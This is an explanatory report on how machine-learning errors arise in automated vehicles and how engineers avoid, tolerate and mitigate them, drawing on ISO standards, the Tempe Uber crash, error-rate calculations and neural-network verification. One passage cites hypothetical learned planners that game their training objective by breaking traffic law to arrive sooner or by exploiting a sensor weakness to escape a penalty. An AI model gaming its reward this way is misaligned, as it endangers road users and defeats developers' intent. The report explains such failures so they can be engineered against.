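# Avoiding, tolerating and mitigating machine-learning errors in safety-critical vehicles

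## How errors in learned components arise and reach the road

An automated vehicle drives itself for part or all of a trip. It senses its surroundings, works out what is there, chooses a path, and steers and brakes to follow it. Much of the software that does this is made up of learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. To train a component to find pedestrians in camera images, for example, engineers collect many images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model reproduces the marks.

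Learned components do jobs that nobody knows how to program directly, and they sometimes give wrong outputs. An output is an error when it differs enough from the correct one to matter for driving. Engineers can make errors rarer (avoidance), build a vehicle that drives correctly despite them (tolerance), or limit the harm once the vehicle no longer drives correctly (mitigation). How well each approach works depends on where the errors come from and how they spread through the vehicle.

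### One pedestrian, from the street to the brakes

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb forty metres ahead. The cameras record her as a patch of pixels, and the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, returns a few dozen points from her body. Perception, the set of functions that turn sensor data into a description of the surroundings, has to recognise these pixels and points as a pedestrian. A detector, usually a neural network, draws a box around her and labels it "pedestrian", starting afresh with each frame, or sensor snapshot. A tracker links the boxes across frames to estimate her speed and record her past positions. Prediction estimates where she will be over the next few seconds. The planner chooses a path and speed that keep clear of her, and the controller turns that choice into steering and brake commands.

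Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, divide an automated driving system into perception, planning and control, and note that machine learning can be used in all three. Some developers instead train a single end-to-end network that maps sensor data directly to a driving path or control commands.

The vehicle does all this only within its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developers designed it to drive itself. An ODD might be motorways in dry weather, or the centre of a single city by day and night.

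### What can go wrong at each stage

The detector may miss the woman, call her a cyclist, or place her a metre nearer the kerb than she is, and the tracker may give her the wrong speed. The detector may also raise a false alarm by reporting a person where there is nobody. Among false alarms, *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) separates "ghost" detections, which disrupt driving more, from boxes that are close to a real pedestrian but slightly misplaced or the wrong size.

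A miss and a false alarm also have different consequences. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score a miss by how hard the vehicle would have to brake, and a false alarm by how much speed the vehicle loses because of an obstacle that does not exist. On two public collections of recorded drives, between 65% and 93% of the detectors' deviations fell below the thresholds for being critical. The share depends on the thresholds chosen, but it is plausible that most deviations are harmless, such as overlooking a parked car on the far side of a junction. This is why the definition of an error above includes only deviations large enough to matter.

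The planner can err even when perception is perfect. It may choose an unsafe path, such as a left turn across an oncoming car with too small a gap, or it may misapply a rule and drive on where it should give way. To an observer, the unsafe left turn looks the same whether the planner misjudged the gap or perception misjudged the other car's speed. A learned planner can also fail because its training rewarded the wrong thing. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, give two hypothetical examples: a component that breaks traffic law to reach its destination sooner, and another that exploits a weakness in its own sensors to avoid the penalty for driving too close to other cars.

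### From fault to crash, when nothing is broken

Safety engineers distinguished faults, errors and failures before cars used neural networks. A fault is a defect in a part. It produces an error, which is a wrong value or state inside the system, and the error becomes a failure when the part no longer does its job. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), part of the ISO 26262 standard, adds that this chain repeats at every level, so the failure of a component is a fault in the larger system around it. For example, if a programmer confuses feet with metres, the software computes a wrong distance, the braking function reacts too late, and the vehicle approaches the car in front too fast. This is a hazard, a state of the vehicle that can lead to a crash, depending on whether anybody is in the way and whether anybody can still act. This report does not cover random hardware faults, such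 as a memory chip that wears out.

This chain starts with something broken, but a learned component can make errors when nothing is broken. If the training images include very few people pushing bicycles, the model may overlook such a person even though the training algorithm ran as it should, the code has no bug and the chip multiplies correctly. A second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such cases. It calls the cause a functional insufficiency and recognises two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the developers' description of what the vehicle should do, such as a missing entry for an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor or the accuracy of a model.

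An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition, some specific feature of the scene, activates it. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. The insufficiency is the system's low perception accuracy, and the triggering condition is the circumstances that made the sign look like a vehicle.

Burton (2022) compares the newer chain with the older one in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*. A gap in the training data or a limit of the model's design leaves a weakness in the trained model. Certain inputs trigger this weakness, and the model gives a wrong output. Later processing may catch or compensate for that output. Burton calls the result a safety-related failure only if later processing does neither and an unsafe action can follow.

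ISO 21448 holds that functional insufficiencies need measures of their own, though it concedes that one could read them as systematic faults. Separate measures seem more useful than treating a thin training set as a fault like any other, because a trained model has no equivalent of the drawing that a mechanic can compare with a faulty part. Salay and colleagues took roughly the other view in 2017. They held that training sets, network layouts and learning algorithms can all contain faults, and that these faults can only raise the error rate.

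On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test vehicle with a driving system developed by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The formal record of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to the NTSB, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. KQED reported from the agency's findings that the system labelled her an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and that its predictions of her path also varied. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation exceeded what its braking function was specified to handle. The system was also insufficiently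 specified because its design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", in the NTSB's words as quoted in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

### Four traits of learned errors

**Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian detector should find.** Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. This definition is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether a child on a scooter or a man halfway out of a parked car counts. The people who label training images may disagree over such cases, and the model then learns from inconsistent labels. Burton points out that a requirement to detect pedestrians also omits the distance at which detection must succeed, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many wrong frames in a row the vehicle can tolerate. In 2017, Salay and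 colleagues drew on earlier work by Spanfelner and others to suggest that human categories of this kind may be inherently unspecifiable, because rules capture them only in part and examples must supply the rest. Developers can write a few partial rules, such as that no pedestrian is nine feet tall, but the training set serves as the specification for everything else, so testers have nothing complete to test against.

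Learned components still make errors after training, in part because any training set is a finite sample of what can happen on the road, and dangerous situations are often among the rarest in it. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) ran CenterPoint, a lidar detector, on 6,019 test frames and looked at a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. In 918 of the frames (15.25%), the detector missed at least one road user in the corridor or placed one more than three metres off. A single detector using only lidar is a poor guide to how a production vehicle with several kinds of sensor would perform.

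A model that overlooks an oddly shaped trailer at forty metres will probably overlook it at thirty-nine, because the model is the same and the picture has barely changed. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) contrast two causes of a wrongly measured position. Rain or snow disturbs each frame separately, so the errors can be treated as independent, while a car with an awkwardly reflective surface causes the same problem in every frame. Errors can also be isolated. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) deals with objects that a detector finds in every frame of a sequence except one.

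A learned component's output carries no reliable sign that it is wrong. Object detectors attach a confidence score to each bounding box, but a missed pedestrian may have no box and therefore no score, so the planner receives a scene that looks complete. Yatbaz and colleagues tested whether the highest score in each frame could warn of misses, treating low confidence as a sign of one. This method scored 0.436 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They think this is probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and so more chances of one very confident detection.

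### Per frame, per encounter, per kilometre

Researchers usually measure a detector's errors per frame. A pedestrian cares about the encounter, the few seconds during which the vehicle approaches her, and the public counts crashes per kilometre. How one of these rates converts into another depends on how errors recur.

Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians per frame, and the vehicle meets 100 pedestrians, each in view for 5.5 seconds. At ten frames a second, that makes 5,500 frames and 55 misses. If the misses are scattered at random, a typical pedestrian is missed in one frame or none, and the tracker fills the gap. If all 55 fall on one woman whose coat blends into the hedge behind her, the detector never reports her. To quantify the difference, assume that 14 missed frames are enough for a collision and that the vehicle meets a pedestrian every 500 metres.

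| | Misses scatter independently | Misses all fall on the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate per frame | 1% | 1% |
| Encounters with 14 or more misses | about 3 in 10,000,000,000,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Distance per such encounter | practically unlimited | 50 km |

The 14 frames and the 500 metres come from a worked example by Salay and colleagues, in which a vehicle travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car. Their tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses. In the worst case, five more frames without braking make the collision unavoidable. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the nine-miss and five-frame figures for another detector, although they apply only to one tracker and one set of speeds.

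The lidar detector in the example missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and in 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. Salay and colleagues raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0% to allow for sampling error. For a miss rate p and an approach of at most 55 frames, the chance of 14 or more independent misses is the binomial sum

Σ C(55, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(55 − k), for k from 14 to 55.

Weighting by how common crowded scenes are gives an upper bound of about one dangerous encounter in 10,000, or one per 5,000 km if there is an encounter every 500 metres. Almost nine-tenths of the bound comes from the crowded scenes, even though their measured miss rate was the lower of the two, because 67 frames were too few to rule out a higher rate.

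The bound also assumes that misses in different frames are independent. Salay and colleagues accept this for typical cars but reject it for unusual ones, where a miss in one frame probably means a miss in every later frame. If the 5% miss rate came entirely from cars that the detector never recognises, the vehicle would miss one stopped car in twenty, about 500 times the bound. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated vehicle with intermittent perception followed another vehicle. Detecting the leading vehicle in more frames reduced collisions only until it was detected in about 75% of them, and the length of the gaps in detection mattered much more. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) allows testers to disregard a single missed frame in the middle of a track if they can prove that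 it is irrelevant to the driving task.

All three rates apply only to the conditions in which their data were collected. The frames in the stopped-car example show a small German city in clear summer daylight, so the whole calculation would have to be redone for a vehicle whose ODD includes winter nights.

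## What counts as avoidance, tolerance and mitigation

Avoidance, tolerance and mitigation each break the chain from a weakness in a trained model to a crash at a different point.

Avoidance means acting before a component produces a wrong output. This includes making the component err less often, for example with better training data, and keeping it out of conditions in which it errs. To avoid an error, developers have to find its cause before the trip on which it would happen, and they have to trust that the error rate they measured will apply on the road.

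Tolerance prevents a wrong output from changing the vehicle's behaviour. For example, the detector misses a woman at the kerb, but a radar picks her up and the vehicle slows as it would have done without the miss. This works only if the vehicle still has enough correct information and that information reaches the planner in time.

Mitigation limits harm once the vehicle is no longer driving correctly or can no longer be relied on to do so. The vehicle brakes hard, slows to a crawl or pulls over, abandoning part or all of the trip. This requires a safer state that the vehicle can reach. A stopped car is much safer in a lay-by than in the middle lane of a motorway.

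The distinction between tolerance and mitigation is based on an older one between reliability and safety. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) defines safety as the absence of accidents and reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements. Tolerance preserves both, while mitigation gives up some reliability to keep the vehicle safe.

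### The wording of ISO 26262

Engineers used these words before applying them to machine learning. FAME's *Safety mechanism* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated driving, reproduces the ISO 26262 definition of a safety mechanism as a technical solution "to detect and mitigate or tolerate faults or control or avoid failures". Its purpose is either to maintain the intended function or to reach and keep a safe state. These two aims correspond closely to tolerance and mitigation, respectively.

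The term "avoid" fits this report's categories less well. A safety mechanism avoids a failure by keeping the system doing its job despite a fault. A radar that makes up for a faulty camera does this, but this report counts it as tolerance. Better training data is not a safety mechanism, because it is not a function that runs in the vehicle. ISO treats safety mechanisms as one kind of safety measure.

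The vocabulary also suits errors that occur when nothing is broken, although these lie outside the scope of ISO 26262 itself.

### Other ways to sort the same measures

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, list four means of making a computer system dependable. Fault prevention keeps faults out, for example through design rules. Fault removal finds and corrects faults, before release or during use. Fault tolerance avoids service failures while faults are present, and fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain and their likely effects. Prevention and removal together make up what they call fault avoidance, which is close to avoidance as defined above. Forecasting gives developers the estimates they need to judge whether the other three means are enough, but it does not itself stop a fault from leading to a crash.

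Mitigation appears in their description of failures, not among the four means. They call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, and they count a degraded mode, in which only some functions still work, as a partial failure. A road vehicle needs a separate category for mitigation, because continuing to drive exposes the passengers and the traffic behind to very different risks from stopping on the hard shoulder.

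Gansch and Adee (2023), two researchers at the car supplier Bosch, adapted the four means to automated driving in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*. They start from what developers do not know rather than from faults, and distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness in a probabilistic model. Epistemic uncertainty is a gap in knowledge that developers are aware of, such as a rate estimated from few observations. Ontological uncertainty is complete ignorance of something relevant, often called an unknown unknown. They illustrate it with a model of a two-planet universe that fails when a third planet turns out to exist.

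Gansch and Adee advise developers to put prevention first because it eliminates the need for further measures. Their advice is convincing where a measure prevents an error completely, since a vehicle that never drives in snow needs no defence against snow-covered signs. If prevention only makes an error rarer, the vehicle still needs tolerance and mitigation. The case for always putting prevention first is then weaker, because halving the share of errors that the vehicle fails to tolerate can prevent as many crashes as halving the number of errors.

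They also argue that prevention and removal can't be enough on open roads, so a vehicle needs tolerance to cope with unforeseen scenarios. But for unknown unknowns, they prefer removal during use. They doubt that tolerance can do much about these, because developers can only design for what they know.

The doubt seems too strong for some designs. A camera network may have no category for a wardrobe that has fallen off a lorry, but the wardrobe still reflects laser pulses. If the planner avoids every solid object that the lidar finds, the vehicle tolerates the network's miss even though no developer anticipated wardrobes. The doubt is better founded for unforeseen hazards that every sensor misses, such as a hole in the road under a sheet of water. Removal during use protects later vehicles, but only after one has driven into the hole.

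Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, draws on four strategies from general safety engineering. Inherently safe design excludes the hazard, for example by not using hydrogen in an airship. Safety reserves are capacity beyond the expected load. Safe fail means that a system stays safe when it fails, like a circuit with a fuse. Procedural safeguards are measures outside the system's core function, such as audits, training and posted warnings.

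For a learned model, he takes inherently safe design to mean a model that people can interpret and that uses only inputs causally related to the outcome. Explaining a complex model's outputs afterwards does not qualify, according to *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), because the explanation is not the rule by which the model decides. Safety reserves become a limit on how badly the model may do in the worst case. Let θ stand for what developers do not know about the conditions of use, such as the share of driving at night. Let R(h, θ) be the expected loss of model h under θ, and R*(θ) the loss of the best model for a known θ. Developers then choose the h that minimises

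max over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ),

which keeps the model from being many times worse than the best one under any of the conditions considered.

Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, applied Varshney's strategies to driving. They judged inherently safe AI to be far off and concentrated on safe fail and safety margins. Their version of safe fail combines functions that detect a wrong output with a response, such as warning the driver to take over. They define a safety margin as the difference between a model's performance in training and on the road, which developers improve by making the model more robust. This is avoidance, because a more robust model makes fewer errors. An extra metre of clearance around a pedestrian is also a margin, but it counts as tolerance because the vehicle passes her safely even if its estimate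 of her position is off by half a metre.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) sorts the 83 software methods in ISO 26262 by how they address faults. Best practices prevent faults, verification and testing find and repair them, and fault tolerance keeps the system from failing when faults remain. By the paper's count, only ten methods serve fault tolerance, and the other 73 are forms of avoidance.

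That balance suits hand-written code better than learned components. Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of the verification and testing methods still applies to a learned component, giving more weight to the methods that the standard recommends more strongly. If the component has no specification but people can interpret how it works, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods apply. If it has a specification but nobody can interpret it, 97% of testing applies but only 26% of verification. A neural network that detects pedestrians has no complete specification, and people can't readily interpret how it works, so its safety depends more on tolerance and mitigation than that of ordinary software does.

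The schemes line up with avoidance, tolerance and mitigation roughly as follows.

| Scheme | Avoidance | Tolerance | Mitigation | Outside all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avižienis and colleagues | prevention, removal | tolerance | no category; fail-safe systems and degraded modes come closest | forecasting |
| Gansch and Adee | prevention (including ODD limits), removal (including updates) | tolerance | no category | forecasting |
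| Mohseni and colleagues, after Varshney | inherently safe design, safety margins | no category | safe fail | procedural safeguards |
| Salay and Czarnecki | best practice, verification, testing | fault tolerance | no category | none |

### Hard cases

An ensemble is a set of networks that do the same task and whose outputs the software averages or puts to a vote. Suppose five networks process the same camera image, one misses a woman at the kerb, and the other four outvote it. The ensemble has tolerated an error internally, but the tracker receives only the correct result of the vote, so from the tracker's side the ensemble has avoided an error. Avižienis and colleagues describe each component of a system as a system in its own right, so either reading is legitimate until the boundary is set. The most useful boundary is the output that the next function receives. By that rule, the five networks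 form one component, and the ensemble is a form of avoidance. They would count as separate channels, and so as a means of tolerance, if each had its own complete path from sensors to output.

A ban on driving in heavy rain is avoidance, and Gansch and Adee likewise classify limits on the ODD as prevention. Pulling over when the rain starts mid-trip is less obviously avoidance, but it still counts if no component has erred yet, because the vehicle stops to prevent an error. The same manoeuvre is mitigation if the vehicle pulls over because its detector has already begun to miss cars ahead.

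Emergency braking usually counts as mitigation, even when it prevents the collision and the trip continues. A vehicle travelling at 40 km/h needs about 31 metres to stop at a comfortable 2 m/s² and about 8 metres at 8 m/s², excluding reaction time. If a second sensor detects the woman at 40 metres, the planner can brake normally, and the vehicle has tolerated the detector's miss. If the sensor detects her only at 15 metres, the vehicle must brake hard. It may still stop in time, but it has not driven correctly, and a driver close behind may run into it.

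Retraining a model after an incident counts as avoidance for later trips, but it does not help on the trip when the incident happened. Avižienis and colleagues count repair as fault removal, but they add that it can also be seen as fault tolerance within a larger system that includes the people who make the repairs. A robotaxi company could then say that its fleet tolerated one car's error even though the car hit someone, so the single vehicle is the better unit for judging safety.

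A remote operator, who assists the vehicle over a data link, can help with any of the three strategies. She helps avoid errors by closing a flooded street to the fleet before any car reaches it. She helps a vehicle tolerate an error if it sends her a query about an unclear object far ahead and she answers in time for it to drive on normally. She mitigates an error by ordering a vehicle that cannot interpret its surroundings to stop. The time available limits what she can do, since a vehicle at 40 km/h covers the 40 metres to the pedestrian in 3.6 seconds.

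Varshney calls the same division of labour a reject option, in which a model declines to answer when it lacks confidence and a person decides instead. Models usually decline when an input lies close to the boundary between two categories. He warns that distance from the boundary is fairly meaningless for inputs unlike anything in the training set, and he would always send rare combinations of features to a person. A moving vehicle that hands over a decision has to slow down early enough for the person to answer.

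### Why detection is not a fourth strategy

Some classifications treat error detection as a separate category. Mohseni and colleagues' later *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) divides techniques into inherently safe models, better performance and robustness, and run-time error detection. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) adopts these classes and concentrates on inherently safe design and run-time detection. Separating detection makes sense for sorting machine-learning research, where methods for detecting wrong outputs form a large field of their own.

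The value of detection depends on the response, however. A monitor that recognises a missed pedestrian but only logs the error does not protect that pedestrian. The same alarm can lead to different responses. If it sounds in the depot, the operator can keep the car off the road, which is avoidance. If it sounds on the road, the vehicle can switch to another channel and carry on, or it can pull over.

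The older schemes treat detection as a step within a strategy. In the ISO definition, "detect" comes first and a response follows. Salay and Czarnecki classify the six error-detection methods in ISO 26262 as fault tolerance, along with four methods for handling the errors found. According to Avižienis and colleagues, fault tolerance consists of detecting an error and then recovering from it. The system can roll back to an earlier state, roll forward to a new one, or compensate with redundant information. Compensation is the most useful of these on the road because a vehicle cannot undo the distance it has driven.

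Tolerance can work without detection. If the software always combines camera, radar and lidar, the other two may compensate for an undetected camera error. Avižienis and colleagues call this masking and warn that it can hide a gradual loss of redundancy. For example, a camera might be badly impaired for weeks before the lidar also fails and leaves the vehicle with too little sensor data. Practical systems therefore generally combine masking with detection.

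### How the three strategies combine

Suppose a vehicle makes one hazardous error per 1,000 km. "Hazardous" here means that a crash would follow if nothing intervened, and an error counts once per encounter, however many frames it lasts. The vehicle tolerates 99% of these errors, and mitigation prevents a crash in 95% of the remaining cases. If e is the number of hazardous errors per kilometre, t the share tolerated and m the share of the rest that the vehicle mitigates, then

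crashes per km = e × (1 − t) × (1 − m) = 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0000005,

or one crash per 2 million km. Each factor is conditional on the one before. The 95% applies only to errors that have already got past tolerance. Avižienis and colleagues define the effectiveness of a tolerance technique, which they call its coverage, in a similar way, as the probability that it works given that an error has occurred.

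The formula is only as accurate as its inputs, which depend on one another. The table uses invented numbers to show the same vehicle over 2 million km under different assumptions.

| Case | Hazardous errors | Tolerated | Left for mitigation | Mitigated | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,000 | 1,980 | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Mitigation works in only half of the cases left to it | 2,000 | 1,980 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
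| Retraining halves all kinds of error equally | 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Retraining removes 1,000 errors that the vehicle would have tolerated anyway | 1,000 | 980 | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| A ban on driving in fog removes 100 errors, 15 of them beyond tolerance | 1,900 | 1,895 | 5 | 4.75 | 0.25 |

The second row shows what happens if engineers measure mitigation on the wrong errors. If they test the emergency brake on a random sample of all 2,000 errors, it may well work 95% of the time. But the 20 errors that reach the brake are not a random sample. For example, fog that hid a pedestrian from both camera and lidar may also hide her from the sensor that triggers the brake. If the brake works in only ten of the 20 cases, the vehicle crashes ten times as often as the engineers expect.

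Avoidance changes the mix of errors as well as their number. In the fourth row, developers have halved the error rate by adding many daylight images to the training set, but the errors they removed were brief misses that the radar would have covered. The share of errors tolerated falls from 99% to 98% even though the tolerance mechanism is unchanged, and the crash rate stays the same. The fog ban removes only 5% of the errors but prevents three-quarters of the crashes, because it removes 15 of the 20 errors that the vehicle could not tolerate. Developers therefore have to remeasure t and m whenever they retrain a model or change the ODD.

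The formula treats mitigation as all or nothing, so braking that cuts the impact speed from 50 to 20 km/h counts as a failure even though it may save a pedestrian's life. It also omits crashes that protective measures cause, for example when a car rear-ends a vehicle that braked hard for an obstacle that was not there.

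## Avoidance: preventing errors through data, training, proof and limits on use

Before release, developers can avoid errors by choosing better data, training differently, proving properties of a network and testing it. After release, they can keep the vehicle out of conditions where it makes errors, or repair its software.

### Data and training

The training set serves as most of a learned component's specification, so a gap in the data is also a gap in the specification. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, describes other ways training leads to errors. Models are biased towards common cases and make more mistakes in uncommon ones. They also learn accidental patterns, as in a system that told bears from dogs by the snow in the background. People sometimes mislabel the images, for example by failing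 to draw a box around an object. The report concludes that learned perception will never be perfect, however carefully developers train it.

Developers can prevent some gaps in the data by writing down what it must cover before collecting it. Salay and Czarnecki propose making these requirements a formal part of the specification. Covering each condition in proportion to how often it occurs on the road leaves few examples of rare conditions, including dangerous ones.

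In the stopped-car calculation by Salay and colleagues, a few hundred more frames of crowded scenes would have greatly lowered the upper bound on dangerous encounters. Crowded scenes dominated that bound because so few of the frames were crowded. If the team had collected 670 crowded frames instead of 67 and found the same miss rate, the rate they had to assume for crowded scenes would have fallen from 11.0% to about 6.5%, with the same allowance for sampling error. The chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames would then have fallen from about 1 in 500 to about 1 in 120,000. Crowded scenes would have added almost nothing to the bound, which would have dropped from about one dangerous encounter in 10,000 to about one in 90,000, still assuming independent misses. Another 600 ordinary frames instead would hardly have lowered it.

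Those extra frames would be test data, so they would not change the detector, only give engineers better grounds for trusting it. Extra training frames from crowded scenes might make it miss fewer cars. Developers have to keep the two sets apart, because a model usually does better on images it was trained on than on new ones.

Some conditions are too rare or too dangerous to collect in large numbers. Developers can show the few real examples to the model more often, alter ordinary images, or generate new ones in a simulator. Altering images works because the correct answer often changes in a known way, or not at all. Salay and Czarnecki write this as

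F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)),

where I is an image, F the function that the model should learn, g a change to the image and g′ the matching change to the output. If g shifts the image ten pixels to the right, g′ shifts every bounding box by the same amount. If g adds light snow, g′ leaves the boxes alone. One labelled photograph can therefore yield many training images at no extra labelling cost, and engineers can use the same equation to test the finished model.

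The equation holds only if the change is mild enough. Heavy artificial snow may hide the pedestrian completely, and a model trained with the old label then learns to report people who aren't visible in the image. Models trained on simulated images also meet different data on the road, a problem the National Academies call sim-to-real shift. Giving rare cases extra weight can also reduce accuracy on common ones, so developers need to check for new false alarms afterward.

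The equation is one kind of partial specification, a rule that every correct output must obey but that does not determine the output. Other rules give sufficient or necessary conditions for an object to be a pedestrian. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing, is almost certainly a pedestrian, but a person in a wheelchair may not fit that description. Developers can use such rules to find bad labels, penalise violations during training and check outputs while the vehicle drives. Salay and Czarnecki point out a difficulty they call the grounding problem. To apply the rule about legs and arms to an image, the software must first recognise legs and arms, which nobody can fully specify either.

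A false rule in a vehicle's design is worse than a missing one. If developers assume that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, the vehicle may detect a pedestrian correctly but wrongly predict where they will go. In Tempe, an Uber test vehicle whose design made no provision for jaywalkers killed a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk.

Once test vehicles are on the road, developers can collect cases that are hard for the model. In the usual method, called active learning, the software saves frames in which the model's confidence is low, people label them, and developers retrain the model. This saves labelling effort because most frames from ordinary driving are easy and would do little to improve the model. But Yatbaz and colleagues found that low confidence is a poor guide to misses, so developers need other triggers, such as a cluster of lidar points where the camera network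 detects nothing. They can also work backwards through a recording. If the detector first finds a woman at 20 metres, software can trace her back to the frames in which she was 40 metres away and the detector missed her.

Errors can also enter through the process that produces the model. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, adapt failure mode and effects analysis, which car makers use to find weak points in a production line. They divide the training pipeline into eleven steps, from collecting requests for data to analysing feedback from the deployed model, and list what can go wrong at each step and how to prevent it. For example, a request may arrive so late that the season changes before anyone collects the data. Camera and lidar clocks may also disagree, which matters because a vehicle at 40 km/h moves about 1.1 metres in a tenth of a second.

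In the standard method, the team rates each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three ratings to set priorities. This can be misleading because, on scales from 1 to 10, a lethal but rare and easily detected failure might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, below a moderate one at 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Schmitt and colleagues, most of whom work at the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, provide a template and examples but do not measure how many errors the analysis prevents. The analysis is probably most useful for getting someone to check details such as the clocks before training starts.

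### How far more data and larger models help

In machine learning, average error often follows a power law: each tenfold increase in data or computing reduces it by roughly the same factor. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) found this pattern at the robotaxi company Waymo as they increased the computing used to train models that predict how road users will move. The training data covered about 500,000 hours of driving. The study concerned prediction and planning, so it does not show how much less often larger detectors miss pedestrians.

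Under a power law, adding data keeps reducing errors, but each further reduction takes more data than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector's miss rate is proportional to N^(−0.3), where N is the number of training examples. Doubling the data then removes 19% of the misses, and halving the misses takes ten times the data. Reducing them to a hundredth takes more than four million times the data. Careful selection of new examples can reduce misses faster than this, because the curve describes adding more of the same kind of data.

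The average also doesn't show which errors remain. A larger model may stop missing pedestrians for single frames, which the tracker would have covered, but keep missing a pedestrian whose coat blends into a hedge. Images deliberately altered to deceive a model are a harder test than ordinary ones. According to the National Academies, the best models on one established benchmark of such images were still not much above 70% accuracy by 2025, despite years of progress. Few pedestrians try to deceive a detector, but the figure shows how much a high score on ordinary images can overstate a model's robustness.

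### What a proof can establish

Much of the conventional checking in ISO 26262 no longer applies when software is learned, as the 2018 scores by Salay and Czarnecki showed. They gave each method a weight R of 1 if the standard recommends it and 2 if it highly recommends it, and set C to 1 if the method still applies and to 0 if it does not. The score is

S = Σ C · R / Σ R,

averaged over the standard's four levels of risk. It is 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing if the component has no specification but people can interpret it, and 0.26 and 0.97 if the reverse is true. They did not score a component that lacks both, which is the usual situation for a pedestrian detector. Losing a second advantage cannot make more methods applicable, so the scores for such a component can be no higher than 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. These numbers count methods, and losing half the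 methods need not mean finding half as many errors.

Formal verification could fill part of the gap, because a computer can prove properties of a network even if no person can interpret it. The best-known example involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises one of five actions: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn, called "clear of conflict". Its designers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes.

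In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove that these networks give sensible advice. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction in which it lies, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Engineers can state requirements in these terms, for example that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

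Each network has 300 hidden neurons, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Once a solver fixes which neurons are passing numbers on, the network reduces to linear equations, and the solver can calculate whether any input in the dangerous region leads to forbidden advice for that combination of neuron states. There are 2^300 combinations, too many to try one by one. The Reluplex solver splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to, and rules out huge groups of combinations together. It either finds an input that breaks the requirement or proves that none exists. Testing cannot provide that proof, because even a small region contains far more inputs than anyone could try.

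Katz and colleagues checked the requirement about an approaching aircraft on 42 networks, and the solver proved it for all of them. They also checked whether one network would always advise either "clear of conflict" or a continued weak left turn when the aircraft were far apart in height. The solver found an input for which the network did neither. It also ran out of time on one of the ten requirements, even though these networks are far smaller than those typically used in computer vision.

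A proof of this kind covers how the network responds to its five inputs, but not whether those inputs are accurate. If a sensor puts the other aircraft in the wrong place, the network may behave as proved and still give the wrong advice.

Proving that a network detects every pedestrian is much harder, mainly because nobody can express that requirement mathematically. The ACAS Xu engineers could define the dangerous region by ranges of distance, angle and speed. An equivalent definition for pedestrians would need a formula that picks out exactly the pixel patterns that show a person, and anyone who had such a formula could use it as the detector. Size also makes proof harder, because a one-megapixel colour image has three million inputs, compared with five for ACAS Xu, and the National Academies report that formal methods do not scale to large, deep networks.

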